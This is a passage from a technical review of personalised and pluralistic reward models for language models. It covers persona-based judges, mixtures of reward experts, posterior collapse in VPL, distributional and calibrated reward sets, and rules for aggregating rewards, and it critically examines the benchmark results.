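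2. The language model turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions for writing personas, and found that the improved instructions also worked with other models and another dataset.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the search to find the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

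The final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples. The method doesn't change any model weights, so it works with commercial models that developers can access only through an API, and a profile written with one model can be used with another.

The checks in this procedure are weaker than they sound, because a user with so few comparisons has very few to hold back. If the system held back four, a set of explanations that predicted no better than chance would get all four right one time in 16. Among ten such independent sets, there is a 48% chance that at least one would get a perfect score, so a persona that reads convincingly could have passed the check by luck.

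### Mixtures of reward experts

The designs so far learn from data that records who made each choice. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, start from ordinary pooled comparisons without any information about the rater. Their reward model contains K small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given prompt. The reward is

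r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y),

where r_k is the score from expert k and π_k(x) is its routing weight. The weights sum to one for each prompt. In training, each expert makes its own prediction about a comparison, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted average of these predictions. A comparison then mostly trains the experts that predict it well, which encourages them to specialise.

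On its own, this isn't enough. Wang and colleagues found that a conventional mixture spreads its weight almost evenly and learns experts that behave almost identically. They add three penalties to the loss:

- **Local sparsity** penalises the router for spreading its weight over many experts on a single prompt.
- **Global balance** penalises uneven use of the experts across a batch of prompts. Without it, the router could satisfy the sparsity penalty by sending everything to one expert.
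- **Expert diversity** penalises correlation between the score gaps that different experts assign to the same pairs.

With these penalties, the model gave a cooking expert 88% of the routing weight for a question about why cooks should crush garlic ten minutes before using it, and gave an academic expert most of the rest. To describe an expert, the researchers give a language model the 20 prompts with the highest routing weights for that expert and ask what the prompts have in common. One description is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem".

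The model adapts to a person by updating only its router, while the experts stay frozen. The update uses an algorithm called Hedge, which shifts weight towards the experts that have predicted the person's choices well. The tests used 50 examples for adaptation, though five already produced a substantial gain. Most of them adapted the model to an attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, and one used simulated users. The experts specialise largely by task and subject, so they may not capture a lasting disagreement between two people about the same kind of prompt. For example, if no expert favours short answers about health, updating the router can't make the model predict the preferences of someone who does.

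### Data, privacy and legibility

The designs differ in what they keep about a person and in what they assume everybody has in common.

| Design | What represents a person | What changes for a new person | What people are assumed to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features, LoRe, PReF | A short list of weights | The weights | The criteria, though each person weighs them differently |
| PAL | A blend of prototypes | The blend | A few typical outlooks |
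| VPL | A distribution over a latent vector | The encoder's input | The link between past choices and tastes |
| SynthesizeMe | A persona and some examples | The judge's prompt | Reasons that a language model can put into words |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Routing weights | The router | Specialised standards that can be recombined |

The amount of data per person is hard to compare because the tests used different tasks. Barreto and colleagues adapted their model with between 10 and 50 comparisons. Bose and colleagues used 50 in one dataset and an average of fewer than four in PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The number of people in the training data also matters. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. Part of this limit disappears only as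 the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest with one comparison per rater. In practice, one is too few, because fitting and checking a person's weights takes several choices by that person.

The raters in the training data must also differ in how they weigh the qualities of a response. If they all weigh brevity and detail in the same proportion, their choices reveal only that combination, and reweighting the learned features cannot separate the two for a new rater. Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the raters' weights vary in every dimension of the feature space. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) requires variation only in the directions that could change which response is best for someone. Kang proves that, for shared-feature models that meet some technical conditions,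 this diversity is necessary and sufficient for the fastest rates of learning.

A different weakness of SynthesizeMe is that it relies on a language model to recognise a rater's taste. Barreto and colleagues gave two 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten choices by one of their simulated raters and asked them to predict another of that rater's choices. Both did no better than chance. The simulated raters had odd combinations of tastes that few explanations would suggest, such as liking adverbs while disliking long answers. A language model's knowledge of people may be more useful when the users have ordinary tastes.

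None of these designs requires a person's name, age or nationality, but adapting any of them to a person requires collecting that person's choices in one place. Barreto and colleagues note that a central system can provide the shared features while each person's weights are learned locally, on more modest hardware. The raw choices could then stay on the user's device, although the weights would still describe the user. Anyone who obtains a persona, including the company that runs the judge model, can read a description of the user in plain English. Wang and colleagues warn that making preference patterns easier to interpret can increase the risk of privacy leaks and misuse of sensitive information.

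The readability that creates this risk also lets users check what the system has inferred about them. A persona is the easiest to check, since a user can read it and object. But correcting it may not change the predictions much. Ryan and colleagues found that with their largest judge, a 70-billion-parameter model, a persona alone did no better than an empty prompt, and the improvement came from the examples. The persona did help with an 8-billion-parameter model.

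Learned weights are harder to interpret, because a feature may not match anything people have a word for. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handcrafted features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy, whose weights would have a clear meaning. Wang and colleagues tested whether their experts' labels described what the experts do. When they gave all the weight to the expert associated with an attribute, that expert corrected more than 60% of the relevant comparisons that the model had got wrong without it.

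### Demographic labels

A simpler way to personalise a model is to ask people for their age, sex or country and predict what their group prefers. But people in the same group disagree, and Bose and colleagues criticise predefined categories for overlooking this variation.

Suppose 60% of people over 60 prefer short answers, the other 40% prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. A model that knows only the age group should always predict "short", and it will be right 58% of the time. More data about the group can't improve on this. A model that has seen one of the person's past choices between short and long answers, and predicts the same again, will be right 82% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the past choice was about something else, such as tone, which is why the other designs need to work out why a person made each choice.

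The direct evidence for this argument is mixed. Ryan and colleagues compared the two kinds of information on PRISM, which records its participants' demographic details. They made the task hard by keeping only pairs on which several judge models disagreed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Size of the judge model | No information about the user | Demographic details | Persona and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
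| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. With the smallest model, demographic details gave better predictions than past choices did. With the middle one, the results were too close to tell which was better. With the largest, past choices were clearly better, and demographic details gave no improvement over having no information about the user. One plausible explanation is that a small model can apply a stereotype but can't work out a person's taste from a few examples.

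## How accurately individual preferences can be predicted

Researchers usually test a preference model on pairs of responses it hasn't seen before and count how often it gives the higher score to the one the person chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The evidence that a personalised predictor has learned something about a person is its gain in accuracy over a pooled reward model, because a pooled model can also predict the choices that most people would make.

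Personalising a model may not improve its predictions and can even make them worse. Barreto and colleagues point out that if users agree, the best pooled model is as good as the best personalised one, and the personalised one may need more data to perform as well because there are more possibilities to choose between. In their experiments, the benefit of personalisation grew with the number of raters and with the differences in their preferences. Kang describes the wider evidence as mixed, citing work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often did as well or better.

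### Simulated users

Many tests use simulated users, whose tastes the researchers choose. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared a pooled model with variational preference learning (VPL), which encodes a user's past choices as a latent vector, and with a new version of VPL. In the two harder datasets, each user chooses whichever response GPT-4 scored higher on the one quality that user cares about, such as helpfulness or honesty. The personalised predictors received at most eight of a user's choices. A simpler dataset has a single prompt about pets and two types of user, who disagree only about cats and dogs.

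| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL | Swap-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types of user | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Varied prompts, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Varied prompts, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

These results are for an 8-billion-parameter language model. With a 3-billion-parameter one, VPL reached 99.7% on the pets, but on the varied prompts it again did no better than the pooled model.

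### When the model ignores the user

Kim and Kim traced VPL's failure with four types of user to posterior collapse. The posterior is the distribution that the encoder returns for a user. When it collapses, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone and the reward model does not use the latent vector, so VPL is effectively a pooled model.

The researchers looked for collapse in several ways. For example, they counted the latent vector's active units, the dimensions whose average value varies noticeably between users. With four types of user, VPL had no active units, even when the researchers varied the weight of its KL penalty a hundredfold. They also replaced the latent vector with random noise, and the predictions barely changed.

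The reward model may learn to ignore the user vector for two reasons. A few noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the vector is unreliable early in training. The reward model can also predict many choices from the prompt and both responses alone. Once it stops using the vector, encoding information about users no longer improves its predictions, and the KL penalty pushes the encoder's output towards the prior.

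The remedy came from an experiment with opposites. For each user, Kim and Kim invented another who made the reverse choice on every pair. When VPL worked on the pets, swapping the choices reversed the sign of the encoder's mean, μ, and left the logarithm of its variance, ℓ, about the same. When it collapsed, swapping changed neither. The new method, swap-guided preference learning, therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

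½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and η is the weight of the second term. The first term is zero only if the two means point in opposite directions, so an encoder whose output doesn't depend on the user's choices always incurs the penalty.

The method has two other parts. The first is a flow, a series of reversible transformations that can turn the encoder's bell curve into a distribution with several peaks. The flow handles information that reverses under a swap separately from information that doesn't. The second part lets the latent vector rescale the reward model's internal representation of each response.

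With four types of user, the full method had 96% of its units active and beat the pooled model by 4.8 percentage points. The flow seems to matter most, since accuracy was 59.1% with the flow alone, about 62.1% with the flow and either of the other two parts, and about 57% with those two parts but no flow.

A model can avoid collapse and still gain little accuracy. With two types of user, VPL had 91% of its units active but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the pooled model. The amount of data per user also affects accuracy. On the four-type dataset with the smaller language model, the swap-guided method's lead fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when it saw only two to four choices per user.

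### Real users

Real users don't apply a single criterion to every response. Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, which puts a written persona and some of the user's past choices in a judge model's prompt, on real choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They kept only questions that seemed to call for a personal answer and pairs of responses on which several judge models disagreed, so low scores are to be expected. After this filtering, the median user had 22 pairs in PRISM and 7 in Chatbot Arena.

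On PRISM, the persona and examples raised the accuracy of the two larger judges by about 2.5 points. On Chatbot Arena, the results were:

| Size of the judge model | No information about the user | Persona and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 54.2% | 54.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| 70 billion parameters | 56.7% | 62.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The gain with the 8-billion-parameter judge is large enough to be credible, but there is no evidence of a gain with the smallest judge. The Chatbot Arena test also had only 89 users. If accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 89 users has a margin of error of about three points, no matter how many pairs each user supplies.

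Ryan and colleagues also trained other personalised predictors on these datasets. On PRISM, VPL scored about 58%, and PAL, which models each user as a blend of typical users, scored 54–57%. Group preference optimisation (GPO), a network that predicts a user's choices from a few earlier ones, scored 55–56%. The judge without user information scored 52–53% at the same model sizes. The trained predictors had the advantage of learning from other PRISM users' choices, which the judge had not done, so some of their lead may come from what PRISM users generally like.

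### Responses written to fit a person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 real people's questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of about five things that this user needs from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid meeting them, and a reward model is correct if it scores the first one higher.

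The two answers in each pair are supposed to differ only in how well they suit the user. Human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. But they also rated the preferred answers higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones, so a reward model can pick some of the preferred answers on general quality alone.

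Without any information about the user, most reward models scored between 60% and 75%. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, at 72–76% depending on the subject. It scored 98–99% when given the user's criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to the overlap between what one user wants and what anyone would want. Style may contribute too, since simple classifiers using only features such as word frequencies and sentence length scored 61–65%. But style can't be the whole explanation, because rewording every answer changed the reward models' accuracy by at most about two points.

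Putting the user's old posts directly into the reward model's prompt lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to guess the user's criteria from the posts, then giving those guesses to the reward model, worked better and often outperformed using no user information.

Ma and colleagues also trained several personalised predictors on Chatbot Arena data and tested them here. The benchmark has one question per user and no past choices, so they had to adapt each method to read a description of the user instead. Averaged over the three subjects, the scores were:

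| Predictor | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, without the added description | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, with it | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 52.7% | 55.3% |

VPL was the best predictor with the larger language model but one of the worst with the smaller one. The model in the first row still received some context about the user, so it isn't a clean pooled baseline. These scores are therefore a poor guide to which design is best, especially for a system that can use a person's past choices.

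A correct description of the user helps only if the reward model responds to it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses, which language models had written in different styles. Each response came with a prompt that made it the best of the four. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. None of the models was a personalised predictor, but the prompts contained all the information they needed to choose the best response.

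The best models chose the right response from a pair 70% of the time and from all four 49% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Their rankings also changed with the wording of the prompt. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of every prompt. Among models that score responses one at a time, the most accurate gave the same ranking for all three versions only 58% of the time. A large language model that ranked all four responses at once was about as accurate, but its rankings were consistent only 16% of the time. If rewording a persona has a similar effect, two personas that mean the same thing could produce different rankings.

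### Whether higher accuracy gives better outputs

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that do well on the group's benchmark also choose better answers. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of six general reward models picked one. A larger language model then scored the picks against the user's criteria. In a second test, the researchers trained the small model by reinforcement learning against each reward model and scored its new answers.

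The rank correlation between accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark and the quality of the answers was 0.26 in the first test and 0.37 in the second, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For Ryan and colleagues' two datasets, the correlations were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a random order would correlate at least as well about a third of the time in the first test and a quarter of the time in the second. They also report 0.92 on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, but any order that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90.

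One of the six models, InternLM2-1.8B, had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, 54%, but the answers it picked scored 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those picked by the benchmark's leader, with 71% accuracy, scored 0.226. Since a 17-point difference in accuracy mattered so little here, a three-point gain from personalisation may not improve the answers at all. However, none of the six models received information about the user, so these tests don't measure what personalisation would add.

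### Too little variety among users

Predictors with shared features can also fail when the raters are too alike. Suppose the features are brevity and detail, and every rater cares twice as much about brevity as about detail. If the model overstates a response's brevity by 1 and understates its detail by 2, the predicted reward for a rater with weights (2, 1) is still correct, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The errors cancel for all the other raters too, so no number of their comparisons can reveal the mistake. But for a new rater with weights (0.5, 2), the predicted reward is too low by 3.5. This problem is called non-identifiability, because the data fit more than one set of features.

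Kang's theorem gives a condition for avoiding it. Let g be the error in a response's features and w a rater's weights. The error changes that rater's reward by w · g, and the average of the squared change over all raters is

gᵀ G g, where G = average of w wᵀ.

The condition covers models whose personal weights are almost right but whose features are wrong enough to change which response they recommend to somebody. It requires this quantity, averaged over prompts and responses, to stay above some fixed positive number for all such models. The condition holds if the raters' weights span the feature space. In the example, adding one rater with weights (0.5, 2) would achieve this.

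The theorem also assumes that each user's best response to each prompt beats the others by some minimum margin. If raters are diverse enough, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate loses only a finite amount of reward in total, however long it runs. If they aren't, the worst-case loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected loss below ε grows only as log(1/ε), so each halving of the loss takes about the same number of extra comparisons.

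Diversity may not be necessary, since Kang's theorem for fixed datasets establishes the fast rate under technical assumptions that don't explicitly include it. However, those assumptions may already rule out the cases in which diversity fails. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of users, whereas in the brevity example the mistaken features leave the existing raters' rewards unchanged and harm only the newcomer. In addition, the theorem describes learning in the long run. Kang's online simulation ran for 400,000 comparisons with ten users, or about 40,000 each. The loss levelled off well before the end, but this is little evidence of what a system can learn from ten choices.

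### Inconsistent people and small gains

No predictor can reach 100% on real choices, because people contradict themselves. Suppose someone picks their usual favourite from a pair with probability p each time. Asked twice, they give the same answer with probability

s = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible predictor of a rater's choices always picks the option the rater is more likely to choose, so its accuracy depends on how consistent the rater is. The rater in *WorldJen* who judged every pair of clips twice gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If every pair was equally hard, the best predictor would be right 94.6% of the time. If the rater was certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would be right 89.7% of the time. For a rater who repeats only 75% of their choices, the maximum accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

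The highest accuracy a predictor could reach for Ryan and colleagues' users is unknown, because there are no repeated judgements to show how consistent the users are. A score of 57% could reflect a poor predictor or inconsistent users. Ryan and colleagues dropped PRISM pairs that a user had rated less than 10 points apart out of 100, which should remove many near-ties, but they also selected pairs that were hard for judge models. The 98–99% that Gemini 3 Flash reached on Ma and colleagues' benchmark isn't a comparable ceiling, since the correct answers there come from written criteria and never vary.

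Inconsistency could also make a person's taste harder to learn, although Kim and Kim found little effect in simulation. When they reversed a quarter of the choices, their method's accuracy with the smaller language model fell from 61.6% to 61.4%.

The value of a gain of a few points depends on how developers use the predictor. If it chooses between two answers, an increase in accuracy from 54% to 57% gives the user the better one three more times in every hundred. In training, small gains can add up. If a predictor is right about 57% of a user's choices between short and long answers, and its errors are independent across prompts, then over 1,000 prompts it will almost certainly favour the right length more often than the wrong one. A policy could therefore learn the user's general preference. But if the errors come from a wrong estimate of the user's taste in certain subjects, training will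 reinforce them, however many prompts are used.

An average also doesn't show which users benefit. Suppose 10% of users have unusual tastes, and personalisation raises accuracy for them from 20% to 60% without changing it for anyone else. The average rises by four points, the same as if accuracy had risen by four points for everyone. The gain concentrated in the 10% matters much more for training, because at 20% accuracy the reward model was usually pushing the policy away from what those users wanted.

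## Models that predict how a population divides

Most of the personalised predictors above need to know which choices came from the same person, and few preference datasets record this. Anonymous data can still contain the size of each split. If 1,000 unnamed raters judged the two answers about sleep, a developer can tell that 300 chose the single-sentence answer, and can train a model to predict that split instead of the majority's choice.

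### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the mean-and-variance version, the network has two outputs for a response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. When a rater chooses a over b, the loss is

−ln Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ).

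Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn from a's distribution is higher than one drawn from b's.

A model can learn σ without knowing who the raters are, by using how a response fares against different opponents. Suppose two ordinary responses have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. The better one wins 99.8% of the time. A third response, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, beats the weaker one 63% of the time and the stronger one 37% of the time. When a response's results depend this little on the quality of its opponent, people are probably judging it by different standards, and the model fits those results by giving the response a larger σ. A single pair isn't enough to learn σ, because a 70–30 vote fixes the ratio of the gap in means to the combined standard deviation at 0.52 but doesn't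 determine either quantity.

The spread comes from the hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons. Because that context can include careless rating, a wide curve doesn't prove a lasting difference in taste.

The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Unlike a bell curve, it can represent a response that half the raters love and the other half hate.

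To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the explained variance,

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of σ(a)²),

where the variance and the average run over responses. It equals 1 if each response has the same score in every context, and it falls as hidden context accounts for more of the variation. They tested it on the relabelled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF.

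| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the mixture. But a developer with only one dataset would struggle to interpret the result, because the mean-and-variance model gives the same figure for the mixed data, 0.53, as the categorical model gives for the harmlessness data alone. The difference between the models may come partly from the categorical model's training, which included a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores.

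The spread of a response's scores can also change which response ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 0.01-quantile of their score distributions, the value that a response scores below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. One of their prompts asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the article has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, because it is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The article has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 0.01-quantile, at 0.03 compared with −1.33.

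| Model trained on both kinds of comparison | Jailbroken response scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

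The improvement comes entirely from scoring responses by a quantile, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. On the test's 187 pairs of responses, the best result cut failures from 47 to 25. The test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and measured only which response got the higher score, so it tests the idea but doesn't show how well a current chatbot resists jailbreaks.

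A low quantile isn't always the safe choice either. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant is worth 10 to a fifth of the students and −1 to the rest, so its low quantile is −1, while leaving it out scores 0. The same rule that blocks the stop-sign article would therefore leave out the grant.

Another weakness is that the method draws the two scores in a comparison independently, although the same rater judges both responses. Raters may disagree a great deal about the formatted plan, but if they compare two copies that differ only in a spelling mistake, nearly all of them will prefer the clean one. If both copies have wide curves with similar means, the model predicts something close to 50–50. To fit the real vote, it has to understate the spread or exaggerate the gap between the means.

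### Sets of reward functions that match the vote

A set of complete reward functions avoids this problem, because each function scores both responses by one standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train such a set so that its members split on each pair in the same proportions as the raters. With ten equally weighted functions and a 70–30 vote, seven should score the formatted plan higher and three the single sentence. Let p be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score a higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

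average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses.

Developers can then train a separate policy on each function. A system could show users a range of answers from these policies, let each user pick a policy, or choose one at random for each request. With random choice, about 70% of requests would get the plan, provided that each policy nearly always follows its function's ranking. One policy trained hard on the pooled score would almost never write the single sentence.

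One function per rater would match every vote, but a much smaller set can approximate how the votes divide. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any ε there is an ε-calibrated set whose size grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the size of the population. To prove this, they pick k raters at random and copy their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers a in a given pair, the share of the sample that prefers a has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible samples is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one sample must do as well as the average. Ten functions can bring ε down to 0.025, a typical error of about 16 percentage points, and 25 can bring it down to 0.01, or 10 points.

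This argument proves that a good set exists but doesn't help find it, because it copies preferences that anonymous data don't reveal. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. No algorithm can therefore do it efficiently in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Raters with consistent preferences can produce some cyclic splits but not others. If three equal groups have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, about 67% of raters prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. No single score can fit this cycle, but three reward functions, one for each group, match it exactly. A cycle of 70–30 majorities can occur only if some raters contradict themselves. Any fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than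 200%, and here they add up to 210%.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They train the first function on the vote shares instead of the majority's choice, and each later one on the error that remains. After every addition they refit all the weights. They tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average size of the majority |
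|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On all four, two to four functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at about six. The comparison counts a single function as voting entirely for one response, so its squared error on a 70–30 pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09. A pooled Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% has no error on that pair. The result therefore doesn't show that a set predicts splits better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities do. The reason to use a set is that it provides several policies that reflect different preferences.

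To measure how different those tastes are, Halpern and colleagues had each function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. Rank correlations between pairs of functions ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR and from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref. Low correlations could mean that the functions capture distinct outlooks, but they could also mean that the later functions have learned noise. With four raters from an evenly divided population, the observed vote share has an expected squared error of 0.0625 from sampling alone. In one published example, the first five functions chose answers to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts. The answers differed in tone and emphasis, but all were neutral.

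Matching the vote might also require a function that disagrees with raters unusually often. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with only a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is useful mainly where raters largely agree, because a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, even the best function would contradict at least 37% of judgements and the worst at most 63%, so no function could count as an outlier.

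### Steering a policy with anonymous choices

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use anonymous comparisons to prepare a system that can later adapt to one person. They work with simulated control tasks, such as driving on a motorway, moving a robot arm to one of four targets, and operating a kitchen. Raters compare recorded runs of a task instead of pieces of text. The method has four steps:

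1. A neural network learns to summarise each run as a list of numbers, φ, from the recordings alone.
2. For every comparison, the system subtracts the rejected run's numbers from the preferred run's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. It keeps each direction w and its reverse, −w, because people may want opposite things.
3. A new user answers some comparisons. The weight of each direction is proportional to exp(average of ln σ(w · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)])), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the direction gives to the user's choices.
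4. The weighted sum of the directions defines the user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

If one direction gives each of the user's choices a probability of 90%, its reverse gives each 10%. The two are therefore weighted 0.9 to 0.1, which leaves a strong net preference. A direction that is irrelevant to the user gives each choice 50%, as does its reverse, so the two cancel out. The crowd is anonymous, but the system must know which answers belong to the new user.

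Kalra and colleagues also built a version that knows which rater made each choice in the crowd data. All the users were simulated, and each wanted one objective above the others. With the robot arm, anonymity cost little. Both versions predicted about 93% of new choices, compared with 55% for a pooled model, and their policies earned average rewards of 28.6 without identities and 31.7 with them. The pooled model's policy earned 16.7. The kitchen results were very different:

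| Possible kitchen tasks | Choices predicted, anonymous | Choices predicted, identities known | Task success, anonymous | Task success, identities known | Task success, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 33% | 83% | 27% |
| 3 | 83% | 84% | 24% | 80% | 18% |
| 4 | 72% | 78% | 5% | 66% | 0% |

With three tasks, the two versions predicted choices almost equally well, but the policy trained without identities succeeded less than a third as often as the one trained with them. The anonymous version's lead over the pooled model was small compared with the variation between runs. Kalra and colleagues call the anonymous version competitive, which fits the arm results but overstates the kitchen results.

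The gap may be partly because principal component analysis depends on the products d dᵀ, which stay the same when a rater's choice is reversed and the difference d becomes −d. The crowd's choices can affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis normally subtracts first. In an evenly divided crowd this average is close to zero, so the directions describe how the runs differ and almost nothing about what people wanted. The other version trains its network to place runs that the same rater preferred close together, so the raters' choices shape the representation. Repeating the anonymous experiment with shuffled labels would show how much the crowd's opinions contribute.

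### Which opinions go together

A model that predicts the split on every question perfectly may still be wrong about which views the same people hold. Suppose raters divide 70–30 on the sleep question and also 70–30 on whether a statement about car-free streets should open with the concerns of drivers. The two minorities could be the same people or entirely different people. In a set of ten reward functions, the same three could score the minority's answer higher on both questions, or three could do so on the first question and a different three on the second. Either set would be perfectly calibrated to both splits. A user who picks a policy because it writes short answers may therefore get one that expresses views on traffic that few people like her hold.

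A trained network will link the two questions somehow, because it applies the same weights to every prompt. This link may be a sensible guess when both questions concern length, but more anonymous comparisons of the same kind can't correct it if it is wrong.

The ambiguity also arises within a single prompt. In one population, half the raters rank three responses B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. A system that let users choose between two responses would have to offer B and C to give everyone in the first population their favourite, but A and C in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pattern to prove that, among voting rules that award points by rank, only those equivalent to the Borda count can be computed from pairwise splits. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their method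 can't guarantee the right share of first choices, and say that raters would need to rank larger sets of responses or choose the best from them.

Noise in raters' answers adds a different error. Halpern and colleagues assume that every rater has fixed preferences, so if 1,000 identical raters each choose the plan 70% of the time, a calibrated set will represent a 30% minority that doesn't exist. Asking the same rater a question twice can reveal this error, and Saravanan and colleagues suggest doing so for a small part of the data. By their formula, about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 single votes and 240 answers on a form that allows "no preference" are enough to diagnose one question correctly with 95% confidence, if the true values lie at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. These bounds are cautious, and their simulations used 512 single votes and at most 64 each of the repeated pairs and the answers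 on that form.

Repeating one question doesn't show how opinions on different questions combine. To measure that, the same rater has to answer both questions, and the dataset has to link the answers. If 1,000 people answer the questions about sleep and traffic, the overlap is the number who are in the minority on both. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each comparison to just one other from the same user is enough for an approximate correction that moves DPO closer to the average reward.

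## Rules for combining many people's predicted rewards

A system that can predict each person's reward still needs an aggregation rule when many people have to share one output. Suppose the council in the earlier example has three drafts, P, Q and R, of its statement on car-free streets. Cyclists make up 60% of residents and drivers the other 40%. A perfect predictor gives the value of each draft to each group:

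| Draft | Cyclists (60%) | Drivers (40%) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Q | 0.45 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

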